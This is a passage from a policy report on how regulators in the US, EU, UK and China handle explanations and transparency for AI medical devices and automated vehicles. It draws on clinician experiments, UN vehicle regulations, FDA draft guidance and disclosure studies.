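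Other experiments have found that explanations help people respond appropriately to advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians given explanations did better on a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Such a measure can improve even if people catch no more mistakes. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised this kind of score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points because people followed correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, but that difference was not significant.

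The US exemption for clinical decision support assumes that professionals will not rely primarily on a recommendation if they can see its basis. These findings weaken that assumption, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments with clinicians described here mostly used images. A list of laboratory values that raised a risk score might be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray.

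### Explanations from language models

A language model can give fluent reasons and references for its answer, which may persuade a doctor more than a heat map does. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answers.

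Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The citations were associated with both kinds of change:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Desirable response | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopt CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Right | Wrong | Keep own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

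The physicians were sensible to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters considered at least one citation supportive, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, the physicians lost most of their resistance to its answer. The last row contains only 48 decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Everyone saw citations, so the experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive.

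In ISO/IEC's terms, a citation is a justification, not a rationale. Doctors may not need to know the model's actual reasons if they can check the source, but the 15 abandoned answers in the last cell suggest that checking sources is harder than expected.

In an Oxford experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners, written explanations of AI advice on chest X-rays led to significant overreliance, and adding heat maps reduced it. Practitioners also benefited more when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, so that wrong advice came with a visibly poor explanation. If a model writes equally good prose in support of right and wrong answers, practitioners lose that clue.

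### Whether trust follows performance

Explanations often make clinicians trust AI more. In the systematic review of medical imaging, 24 of 33 assessments found an increase in trust or confidence. But Nicolson and colleagues found that trust in their model changed little after participants saw the explanations, and if anything fell slightly. Some participants found the explanations confusing, and others noticed that the model did not estimate age the way a clinician would.

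Higher trust in a model benefits patients only if the model is reliable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations often raised trust in effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, which is what defenders of explanations hope for. But explanations occasionally made clinicians more willing to accept wrong recommendations, and clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations to trust. A doctor might correctly believe that a tool is reliable overall and still follow it when it is wrong.

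Asking doctors whether they like an explanation is an uncertain way to choose one. At Johns Hopkins, the type of explanation changed physicians' diagnoses but had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice. Nicolson and colleagues, however, found that participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, though in a group of only ten. A company selling a product also has a reason to prefer explanations that increase trust, whether or not they make doctors more careful.

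### Accountability when the explainer has an interest

People also ask for explanations so they can challenge a decision or establish who was at fault. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for this. Their standard example is a bank that refuses someone a loan and has to explain why. The bank knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest.

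It can do so without lying, because many explanations are available:

- Four common methods gave markedly different accounts of one prediction by one model.
- In a credit dataset with 20 inputs, each applicant had more than 100 possible explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if…".
- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model.
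- The bank can also choose the comparison group for SHAP, which affects the result.

An outsider could reject unreasonable explanation methods, but many plausible ones would remain. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so a court or regulator cannot show that the bank chose the wrong explanation. An explanation can also look convincing without being reliable. On a breast cancer dataset, they found that SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

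They advise an examiner to test the system directly. Checking whether an explanation fits the model already requires the ability to submit cases and see the decisions. An examiner with that access can choose cases to test for discrimination or other faults, and no longer needs the company's explanations.

Bordt and colleagues consider medical diagnosis cooperative "to a degree", because a company building a tool for skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to succeed. This seems right for everyday use, but after a missed cancer, the maker, the hospital and the doctor may each want an explanation that puts the blame on someone else. Explanations may serve patients poorly even without such a conflict. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

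Event records leave less room for this kind of choice. Uber's car stored its classifications of Elaine Herzberg before anyone knew there would be a crash. A company can still withhold a record or show only part of it, as Cruise did, but that is easier to prove than a self-serving choice between two plausible explanation methods.

People who accuse a company can choose a misleading explanation too. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could predict the scores fairly well and still misrepresent how COMPAS calculated them.

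The case for putting validation first also faces the problem of interested parties, because makers usually run the tests that FDA reviews. A company can choose favourable hospitals or leave out difficult patients. Safeguards like those in the IDx-DR trial, such as thresholds fixed in advance, limit this. An examiner who followed Bordt and colleagues' advice would go further and test the device on patients the maker had not selected.

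## From 2020: Vehicle approval requires makers to explain the safety design

Under type approval, an authority can run its own tests before anyone buys the car, which is the kind of access that Bordt and colleagues recommend for examiners. This works well for requirements that a test can check, such as stopping distance. The UN's steering rules, Regulation 79, extended the approach to early automation by setting specific requirements for each steering function. But no authority can test every situation that a car might encounter while driving itself, so from 2020 regulators also required makers to explain how they had designed the car to be safe.

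### Automated lane keeping

The United Nations adopted Regulation 157, its first rules for an automated driving system in traffic, on June 24, 2020. The rules came into force in January 2021 and cover systems that steer, brake and accelerate within a lane without the driver's input. The driver must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must reduce the danger itself, for example by stopping.

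UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle rules, published the original text as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). It allowed only passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. In practice, this limited use to motorway traffic jams. An amended version in force since January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), permits lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

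The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the regulation gives numbers for some cases. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid it if the time to collision at that moment, in seconds, is greater than

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the room needed to lose that speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, expressed as a time. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before full braking. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster (36 km/h), the limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

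The regulation's guidance also includes a model of a driver who anticipates danger, takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes in proportion to the risk. If this driver would still have crashed, the collision counts as unpreventable. An authority can apply both standards to an opaque system because they depend only on positions and speeds.

The authority tests the car on a track and on public roads. It chooses the details of each track test, and the car has to pass under any combination of speed, curve and other conditions that its maker designed it to handle. This makes it harder to tune a car to a known test. Simulation can supplement these tests but can't replace them. The maker has to show in its documents that the car remains safe in untested conditions.

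### The documentation package

Those documents come in three parts:

| Part | Content | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | Brief description of the system | The authority, as part of the approval |
| Formal package | Functions, control strategies, layout and safety concept | The authority, for at least 10 years after production ends |
| Confidential analysis | Hazard analysis, test plans and results | The maker, for 10 years after production ends |

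In the formal package, the maker explains in simple terms what the system does and what its control strategies are, meaning its ways of staying safe in particular conditions, such as lowering the maximum speed in fog. The maker also lists every input and output, describes how each input affects the system's behaviour, and outlines how the car perceives its surroundings and makes decisions. In the safety concept, the maker describes the measures, such as a backup system, that keep the car safe both when something breaks and when everything is working.

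Sometimes the maker must justify a design choice as well as describe it. Under the 2021 text, the car may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. The maker chooses the signs and must support the choice with documented evidence. An assessor could object, for example, that blinking doesn't show the driver is available, because a driver absorbed in a film also blinks.

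The confidential part contains the analysis behind the safety concept. The maker must trace possible hazards, such as failing to brake, back to the design faults that could cause them, and work out what would happen if a component, such as a camera, failed. The analysis must also cover cases where nothing has broken but the system misinterprets its surroundings.

The maker can keep this material, the most detailed evidence of safety, on its premises as long as the authority can inspect it there. This protects trade secrets, but an official who wants to re-examine an approval after a crash would have to go back to the maker for the material.

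### What the assessor verifies

The United Nations requires the assessor to spot-check selected hazards, but not to check the whole analysis. The spot checks must establish that the argument is "understandable and logical" and that the maker has built what it describes. The assessor also checks that the maker has completed its test plans and that the plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios.

The authority then compares the car with the documents. It simulates a fault in at least one unit, for instance by feeding in the signal a broken sensor would send, and sees whether the car reacts as predicted in the hazard analysis. It doesn't test several failures at once. The test checks the maker's explanation, because a false description of how the car responds to that fault would fail.

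Assessors must be competent in two engineering standards, one on malfunctions and one on hazards, such as a missed detection, that arise without a malfunction. Assessors must also understand the links with cybersecurity, but the regulation doesn't mention competence in machine learning. An assessor who is well qualified to ask what the car does when its perception fails could therefore be poorly qualified to ask why it failed.

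One country's assessment affects many others because the parties applying Regulation 157, of which there were 59 in June 2025, recognise one another's approvals under the UN agreement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). The authority that grants an approval notifies the others afterwards. An April 2026 proposal, described in *UN R157* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), would give authorities wherever the system can operate at least 30 days' notice, brief details of the system and its operational design domain, and a chance to comment.

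### Vehicles with no driver to take over

The EU went further with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles. It applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to cars that park themselves. Makers could initially register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added tests and a 30 km/h speed limit for self-parking cars, as a step towards lifting the cap for them.

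The documentation package has the same three parts, but the maker must keep its safety analysis open to inspection even after approval. The authority also audits how the company manages safety, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

The maker proposes its own threshold for acceptable risk. The Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure, based on crash data for human drivers. No company could demonstrate this by test driving before sale, because showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the figure would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving 10 hours a day would need about five and a half years to log those hours.

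Makers therefore rely heavily on simulation, and the Commission requires them to explain the simulator in unusual detail. They must write a "simulation handbook" that documents the simulator's validation data, compares its results with real tests and estimates the uncertainty. They must also vary the simulator's parameters to find which affect the results most.

### Machine learning and training data

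The Commission's 2022 regulation has only one requirement specific to machine learning. If a maker uses "continuous learning algorithms", it must document how those algorithms process data. Regulation 157 has the same clause. The clause would apply to a car that keeps learning on the road, but probably not to one whose model the maker trained beforehand and then left unchanged.

Neither regulation explicitly requires the maker to say where its training images came from, who labelled them or which situations were rare. The EU regulation's detailed rules on data concern the data used to validate the simulator. So a maker has to say which inputs most affect its simulator's results, but not which parts of an image most affect whether its network recognises a pedestrian.

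An authority would still have a good argument for demanding information about the training data. Both regulations require evidence of how the maker arrived at the system's logic during development, and for a trained model that evidence would be incomplete without the training data. But another authority could read the same requirement as covering only software design documents.

The general requirements also fit a trained model poorly. A maker can easily describe how an input affects the car's behaviour when the input is a rain sensor that lowers the speed limit. But a camera supplies millions of pixel values, and the effect of each one depends on the others. The maker can truthfully write that the camera is used to detect objects, but the assessor learns very little from that.

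Under one EU rule about the reasons for a decision, a vehicle that can't avoid endangering someone's life must not weigh people by personal characteristics. If engineers wrote the decision rules by hand, an assessor can read them to check for such weighting. With a trained model, the assessor would have to compare its responses to pairs of situations that differ only in, say, a pedestrian's age. The tests listed in the regulation do not include such pairs.

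### What drivers must know about assistance systems

Driver assistance raises a different problem because a person has to catch the system's mistakes. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that control steering and speed at the same time while the driver remains responsible. In the EU, it applies only to cars fitted with such a system, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

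Makers again submit a documentation package, which the authority combines with track and road tests and the maker's monitoring of cars in use. The wording of each requirement indicates how firm it is. If the system "shall" do something, it must do so in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, circumstances may excuse a failure. If it "shall be designed to" do something, the behaviour is difficult to test directly, so the authority examines the design instead, for instance by analysing the control strategies, and the maker's explanation is the main evidence.

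The car must give drivers enough information to supervise it, and the maker must provide educational materials about its use, so that drivers don't misunderstand or overestimate the system. This is basis information, and it has the same weakness as in medicine. A driver may know that the car sometimes misses stationary vehicles but not know whether it has seen the one ahead.

UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the materials. It also warns that the better a system works, the less closely drivers tend to supervise it. The car must therefore check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver is inattentive, the car warns them and eventually stops if they don't respond. This monitoring can detect a driver who is looking away, but not one who is looking at the road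 while thinking about something else.

Advertising can undo the effect of a careful manual. The introduction to Regulation 171 says that makers should not promote these systems with terms that national authorities have found misleading.

### Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla

Japan approved Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot in November 2020 under national rules, before Regulation 157 came into force. The system could take over below about 30 km/h and keep driving up to about 50 km/h. Honda said it had simulated around 10 million situations and driven test cars about 1.3 million kilometres on motorways. It offered only 100 cars with the system, all on lease.

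Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for speeds up to 60 km/h. Mercedes publicly described the system's backup steering and braking, and its sensors, which included microphones to detect emergency vehicles and a sensor to detect wet roads. In December 2024, the authority approved a version for speeds up to 95 km/h.

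These public accounts contain test totals, operating limits and parts of the safety design, but not the hazard analysis. A total such as 10 million simulations is hard to interpret without knowing which situations Honda simulated and how often the car failed.

Tesla asked the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, to approve its supervised driving system under Regulation 171 and sought an EU exemption for behaviour that the existing rules didn't cover. To get such an exemption, a maker has to explain why its technology doesn't fit the rules and supply test results showing that it is at least as safe as those rules require. In November 2025, Tesla said it had driven more than a million kilometres in internal tests on European roads. The RDW said Tesla was due to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, but did not promise approval.

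### Explaining a design and explaining a decision

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe shows how useful an explanation of the design can be. An assessor who read one before the car went on the road could have questioned the one-second wait before hard braking and the lack of any provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the explanation would not have shown why the software misclassified Elaine Herzberg.

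Suppose a car on a motorway fails to brake for an overturned lorry because its perception network classified the lorry's pale roof as sky. An authority that understands the architecture can explain that the network produces a list of objects, the planning software brakes for objects on the list, and the lorry wasn't on it. But the authority still doesn't know why the network misclassified the roof. The training images may have contained too few overturned lorries, or low sun could have washed out the edges. More images would help in the first case, while the second might require another sensor or a limit on when the car can drive itself.

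Defenders of the design approach could reply that a safe car doesn't depend on perfect perception. If the car also has radar, it may detect the lorry whatever went wrong with the camera. This is a strong argument, but how strong depends on how often the two sensors fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss one obstacle in a million. If half of the camera's misses happen in conditions in which the radar also fails, such as heavy spray, both will miss one in 2,000. To choose between these estimates, the authority needs either some understanding of why the sensors fail or a very large number of tests in difficult conditions.

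Tesla describes its supervised driving software as a single end-to-end neural network, so there may be no separate list of objects or hand-written planning rule to explain. The maker can still explain the operating limits, the driver monitoring and what happens when a component fails. The authority has to rely much more on tests to assess the driving itself.

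## From 2021: Regulators ask for public information about AI devices

Vehicle makers keep the most detailed parts of their safety analysis confidential, and device makers do the same with much of what they send FDA. From 2021, medical regulators advised makers on what to tell the public, including doctors, patients and hospitals deciding what to buy. They asked mainly for basis information, such as who was in the training data and how well the product did in tests. They wanted an explanation of how the model reached its result only if the maker had one to give. None of this advice is binding. A separate US rule on health records did bind software developers, but the government is abolishing it.

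### The principles of 2021 and 2024

FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued ten principles of good machine learning practice in October 2021 (date from Wilson Sonsini's *FDA and Other Agencies Jointly Publish Machine Learning Transparency Guiding Principles*). Two concern explanation. Principle 7 focuses on "the performance of the human-AI team", including whether people can interpret the model's outputs. Principle 9 is that users should receive "clear, essential information". A maker could follow both by testing doctors together with the software and writing a good manual, without explaining any individual result.

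In June 2024, the three regulators added principles on transparency, which Britain's MHRA published as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The principles define a model's "logic" as information about how it reached an output, or about the basis for a decision. They define explainability as how well a person can understand an explanation of that logic, and transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its "intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic".

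The regulators value giving users the model's logic because it helps them assess an output critically before they act on it, but they ask for it only if it is "available and easily understood". They attach no such condition to disclosing known biases, failure modes or groups of patients missing from the training data. A maker that chooses an opaque model can therefore follow the principles by disclosing everything except how the model works. The regulators do not ask whether a readable model would have been just as accurate, which would be Rudin's first question.

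MHRA describes the principles as "considerations" for good practice. A company that ignores them breaks no law.

### FDA's draft guidance of 2025

FDA set out its own expectations in much more detail on January 7, 2025, in the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Every page is marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

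FDA had still not finalized the draft in October 2026. It had put the draft on its second-tier list for the 2026 fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency then moved the draft to the top tier for the 2027 fiscal year. A first draft on generative AI is also a top priority for that year.

How much a maker should explain depends on who is reading:

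| Reader | The model | The data |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model | Sources, cleaning, labelling, storage, and how the maker kept test data separate |
| Users, through the labelling | High-level description of the methods and architecture | Sources, study sites, sample size and demographics |
| The public, through the summary | Class of model, such as a convolutional neural network, and its limitations | Size, sources and demographics |

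The first row sets a demanding standard, covering the model's inputs, architecture and parameters, and the quantity that training minimised. Yet someone who could rebuild the model from this description might still be unable to say why it flagged a particular patient. FDA acknowledges that, while a user can follow a simple decision tree, a complete explanation of a deep neural network may not be feasible even if the user has all the inputs and weights. Users may then be unable to "easily and independently verify" whether a recommendation is appropriate. This is in tension with FDA's view that complex software can still qualify for the clinician-review exemption.

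FDA doesn't recommend post-hoc explanations to fill the gap. It writes that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase a user's confidence in its output, but "could also significantly mislead users" if the maker has not designed and validated them well for their audience, so it advises makers to test them. Heat maps have performed badly enough in experiments to justify this caution. If FDA applied the advice strictly, a maker that added a heat map would need evidence about the map as well as the model, and it would be easiest to leave the map out.

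For some products, FDA suggests a study in a clinic that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they then did. Such a study would provide some evidence on whether a list of contributing measurements helps doctors, which the ImmunoScore study left open. But FDA lets makers choose the method, and many would not have to submit such a study.

The draft also states that telling users about a significant clinical risk, for instance from poor performance in one group of patients, "may not be an adequate risk control", and the maker may have to fix the device. FDA is less careful about trust. It reports that transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, and presents this as a benefit without distinguishing good devices from bad ones.

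### How a true figure can mislead

One of FDA's examples shows why a published accuracy figure needs explanation. Two phone apps use the same model to detect the same skin disease, but the first rejects more photographs as low quality. Some of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases.

Suppose two apps use the same model and each receives 1,000 photographs (the numbers are invented). The model is right on 95% of the 900 easy ones and 50% of the 100 hard ones. An app that answers every time is right in 905 cases, or 90.5%. An app that rejects 80 of the hard photographs is right in 865 of the 920 it answers, or 94%. The second app's accuracy is higher only because 80 people get no answer.

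FDA recommends that makers check the share of rejected cases and recalculate the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. The second app would then score 86.5%. A hospital comparing two products needs to know the share of cases each one rejected, but FDA's list of items for the public summary does not mention rejected cases. IDx reported how many participants received no usable result from its retinal software, so a maker can easily include this number.

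### The health records rule

Much predictive software reaches doctors through the electronic health record, the system in which a hospital keeps patients' notes and test results. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to National Law Review.

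In late 2023, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-1, that made disclosure a condition of certification. According to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*, the rule took effect in March 2024, and developers had to comply from December 31 of that year. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

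If the software included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk of readmission, the developer had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs;
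- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

All of this is basis information. A hospital could use it to check whether the developer had trained a readmission score on patients like its own, but a nurse could not use it to find out why a particular patient's score was high. The requirement applied to tools that came as part of the certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a hospital that bought a tool separately could not count on getting the list.

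ONC proposed to drop the requirement in December 2025, a year after developers first had to comply. It planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one that contains this requirement. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to ONC about the proposal in February, comparing the attributes to a nutrition label.

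ONC has a point about utility, since doctors in a hurry probably don't read 31 items about a risk score, and the experiments on explanations tested heat maps and written reasons, not lists. But a year is a short time to demonstrate a benefit, and doctors were not the only possible readers. Someone choosing software for a whole hospital might read the list once and reject a tool that nobody had validated. The list could also influence developers, just as a food manufacturer that has to print the amount of salt on a label has a reason to use less, which helps even people who never read the label.

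The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC had significantly scaled back its plans and removed only 14 criteria. The rule still removed the source attributes, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion is the projected saving from the whole rule, so it does not show what the attributes cost developers.

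ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) generally takes effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after its publication on October 28, though a few amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. Until December 27, the requirement remains in the regulations. After that, special controls will still require makers of some devices, such as sepsis software, to give users information about the basis for the device's output. Developers of risk scores that FDA does not regulate will still have to let professionals review the basis for the scores, but no federal rule will specify what that includes.

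### What the public summaries contain

The voluntary advice has had little visible effect on what makers disclose. Researchers scored 1,012 public summaries of AI devices that FDA authorised between 1970 and December 2024. They looked for 17 categories of information about how the maker developed the model and how it performed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance, such as sensitivity.

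Scores rose by 0.88 points after the 2021 principles, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.23. The average for all years must lie between the earlier and later averages, so if 0.88 is the simple difference between them, the later summaries scored at most about 4.2. The principles may not have caused even this increase, because products also changed over the same period, and a company selling only software has more to report about its model than one selling a scanner that includes some AI.

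Other researchers examined 691 devices from the same FDA list, authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. The two sets overlap heavily, so the second study is not independent confirmation, but it counts particular items:

| Item | Summaries that reported it | Where FDA's 2025 draft recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) | Labelling |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) | Labelling and public summary |
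| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) | Labelling and an optional "model card" |
| Assessment of bias between groups | 60 (8.7%) | Labelling |
| Demographics of participants | 31 (4.5%) | Labelling and public summary |

A model card is a short standard description of a model, its performance and its limits. FDA provides a sample but does not require makers to use one.

Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and only three reported outcomes for patients. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that gave one. Manufacturers described some kind of safety assessment for 195 devices.

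Some of these omissions are less alarming because the list includes large machines in which AI is one component, such as a family of Siemens body scanners. A sensitivity figure for cancer would not make sense for a scanner, because it produces the picture and a doctor makes the diagnosis. The missing demographics are harder to excuse. Any product tested on people has demographics to report, and a hospital with mostly elderly patients needs to know whether the maker tested the product on elderly people.

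The summaries are so thin partly because of what the law requires. About 97% of the 691 devices went through the 510(k) route, for which the regulations require a summary with enough detail for a reader to understand why FDA found the product equivalent to an earlier one. A maker can do this largely by comparing the two products' purpose and technology.

The second group of researchers also looked for problems after sale and found 489 reports of adverse events, involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Makers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, and about three-quarters of the recalls involved software. These numbers probably understate the harm from wrong outputs. It is obvious when an automated car hits someone, and the company has to report it, but a patient whose tumour was missed by software may learn of the disease a year later, and perhaps no one will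 connect the delay with the software.

### What FDA reads and what the public reads

A public summary that omits the sample size does not prove that FDA never saw one. Writing in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, Diab and Lotter distinguished the rigour of FDA's review from what is made public, and objected to the conclusion that FDA authorises devices on almost no evidence.

A scorer working from a partly redacted summary like ContaCT's would be grading only the published part of what the company submitted to FDA. The studies therefore can't establish how many devices FDA authorised on weak evidence.

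FDA decides whether a device is acceptable for its stated use across the country, but a hospital has to decide whether it will work on its own patients, with its own scanners, and better than a rival product. If FDA's review stays confidential, however rigorous it was, the hospital learns only that FDA found the device acceptable. The hospital can ask the maker for the other information it needs, and a large one may get it by making disclosure a condition of purchase, but a small clinic has little bargaining power.

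Outsiders also cannot confirm that the review was rigorous. An auditor with access to the confidential files could settle much of this by scoring a random sample of submissions on the same 17 categories. If the files averaged 15 where the summaries averaged 3, FDA could fix the problem by publishing more of what it already has, without asking makers for new evidence. If the files also scored low, the critics' objections would apply to the submissions as well as the summaries.

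## From 2022: Chinese, European and British rules on explaining medical AI

Some regulators outside the United States have dealt with opaque models more directly. In 2022, China's device reviewers set out what they expect from makers of opaque algorithms. A European Union law will require makers of diagnostic software to help hospitals interpret the software's outputs, starting in August 2028. Britain's regulator announced a project on interpretability that has led to advice but no new legal duties.

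### China: finding out when the software fails

China's reviewers had already published their priorities for deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, in 2019. *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点* ("review points for deep-learning decision-support device software") describes deep learning as a black-box algorithm that depends on massive amounts of data and computing power. The reviewers concentrated on data quality, whether the algorithm works on new cases, and the risks in clinical use.

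In March 2022, the regulator's Center for Medical Device Evaluation followed this with a guideline for AI devices in general. It treats an algorithm as a white box if people choose the features it uses and can connect them with medical knowledge. For example, software that measures a lung nodule's diameter and applies a threshold would be a white box. If the algorithm finds its own features, it is a black box, and the maker should analyse which factors affect its performance. The Center also recommends linking a black-box algorithm to existing medical knowledge to make it easier to explain.

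The maker can analyse those factors without examining the model's internals. Suppose that software for finding lung nodules on CT scans detects 920 of 1,000 nodules in a test (the numbers are invented). Splitting the results by slice thickness shows that it found 760 of 800 nodules on thin slices (95%) but only 160 of 200 on thick ones (80%). The maker can train the model on more thick-slice scans or restrict the product to thin-slice scans, and warn users either way. For lung software, the reviewers expect stated limits on, for example, the scanner, radiation dose and nodule size.

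FDA's special controls for sepsis software also call for results by subgroup, but the Chinese analysis covers equipment and features of the disease as well. A radiologist can learn from it when to be suspicious, which a heat map often doesn't show. But it is limited to factors that somebody thought to examine, and it doesn't explain why thick slices cause problems.

The link to medical knowledge is harder to judge. A maker might show that its software responds to a nodule's spiky edge, which radiologists already associate with cancer. That would be some evidence that the software isn't relying on a shortcut, such as a label printed on the image. But a maker that needs a medically plausible story can usually find one, and plausible stories have misled surgeons before. A model may also detect something real that medicine has not yet described, in which case its maker would have no link to offer.

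The AI guideline does not bind applicants. Chinese registration guidelines usually include a statement to this effect. One example is the guideline for PET/CT scanners, reproduced in 国家药监局 (2022), a collection from China's National Medical Products Administration. According to that guideline, the authorities do not enforce it as a regulation, and applicants may use another method that satisfies the regulations if they supply detailed evidence. In practice, an applicant that departs from the AI guideline has to persuade the same reviewers who use it.

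### What European certifiers ask

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, does not mention explainability. Makers must show that their software performs reliably and must tell users about its purpose, performance and risks. The notified bodies that certify devices nevertheless ask about explanations. Their questionnaire for makers, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), which the association published jointly with an alliance of German notified bodies, covers everything from the training of staff to the withdrawal of the product. For each question it cites the law or standard behind it, if there is one:

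| Question to the maker | Basis cited |
|---|---|
| How far do the results rest on causal relationships ("explainable AI")? | Standards on quality management and software |
| Why did you not use a simpler, more interpretable model? | None |
| Have you considered showing which features drove an individual prediction? | None |
| Have you considered how the features would have to change to reverse a prediction? | None |
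| Do users trust the product blindly, or check its results? | Standard on usability |

The second question is the one Rudin would ask, but it is one of those with no legal basis. Team-NB describes the questionnaire as a reference to best practice and does not claim that it is mandatory. A maker could answer the third and fourth questions, which apply mainly to data in tables, by recording that it had considered and rejected the idea.

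The first question confuses two things, because SHAP contributions and similar explanations are not causal.

The last question may be the most useful, because answering it requires evidence about people. A maker could gather that evidence by giving doctors some wrong results and counting how many they accept, as researchers have done. The notified bodies also want the maker to consider that users may misunderstand an explanation, so they treat a bad explanation as a risk in itself.

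Outsiders cannot tell how makers answer, because the EU requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. Researchers have found the FDA's summaries thin, and they would have even less information to study in Europe.

### Article 13: helping the hospital interpret the output

The AI Act of 2024, which also regulates general-purpose models, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. European device law normally puts software that informs a diagnosis, such as a program that scores chest X-rays for possible lung cancer, in class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to assess it. The MDCG, the group through which EU governments coordinate device rules, confirmed in joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board that an AI device in these classes is high-risk under the Act (MDCG, 2025).

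Under Article 13, the company must make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation using the system, here the hospital. The instructions must give basis information, including the software's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it could become dangerous. Where appropriate, this information must also include its performance for particular groups and the data behind it.

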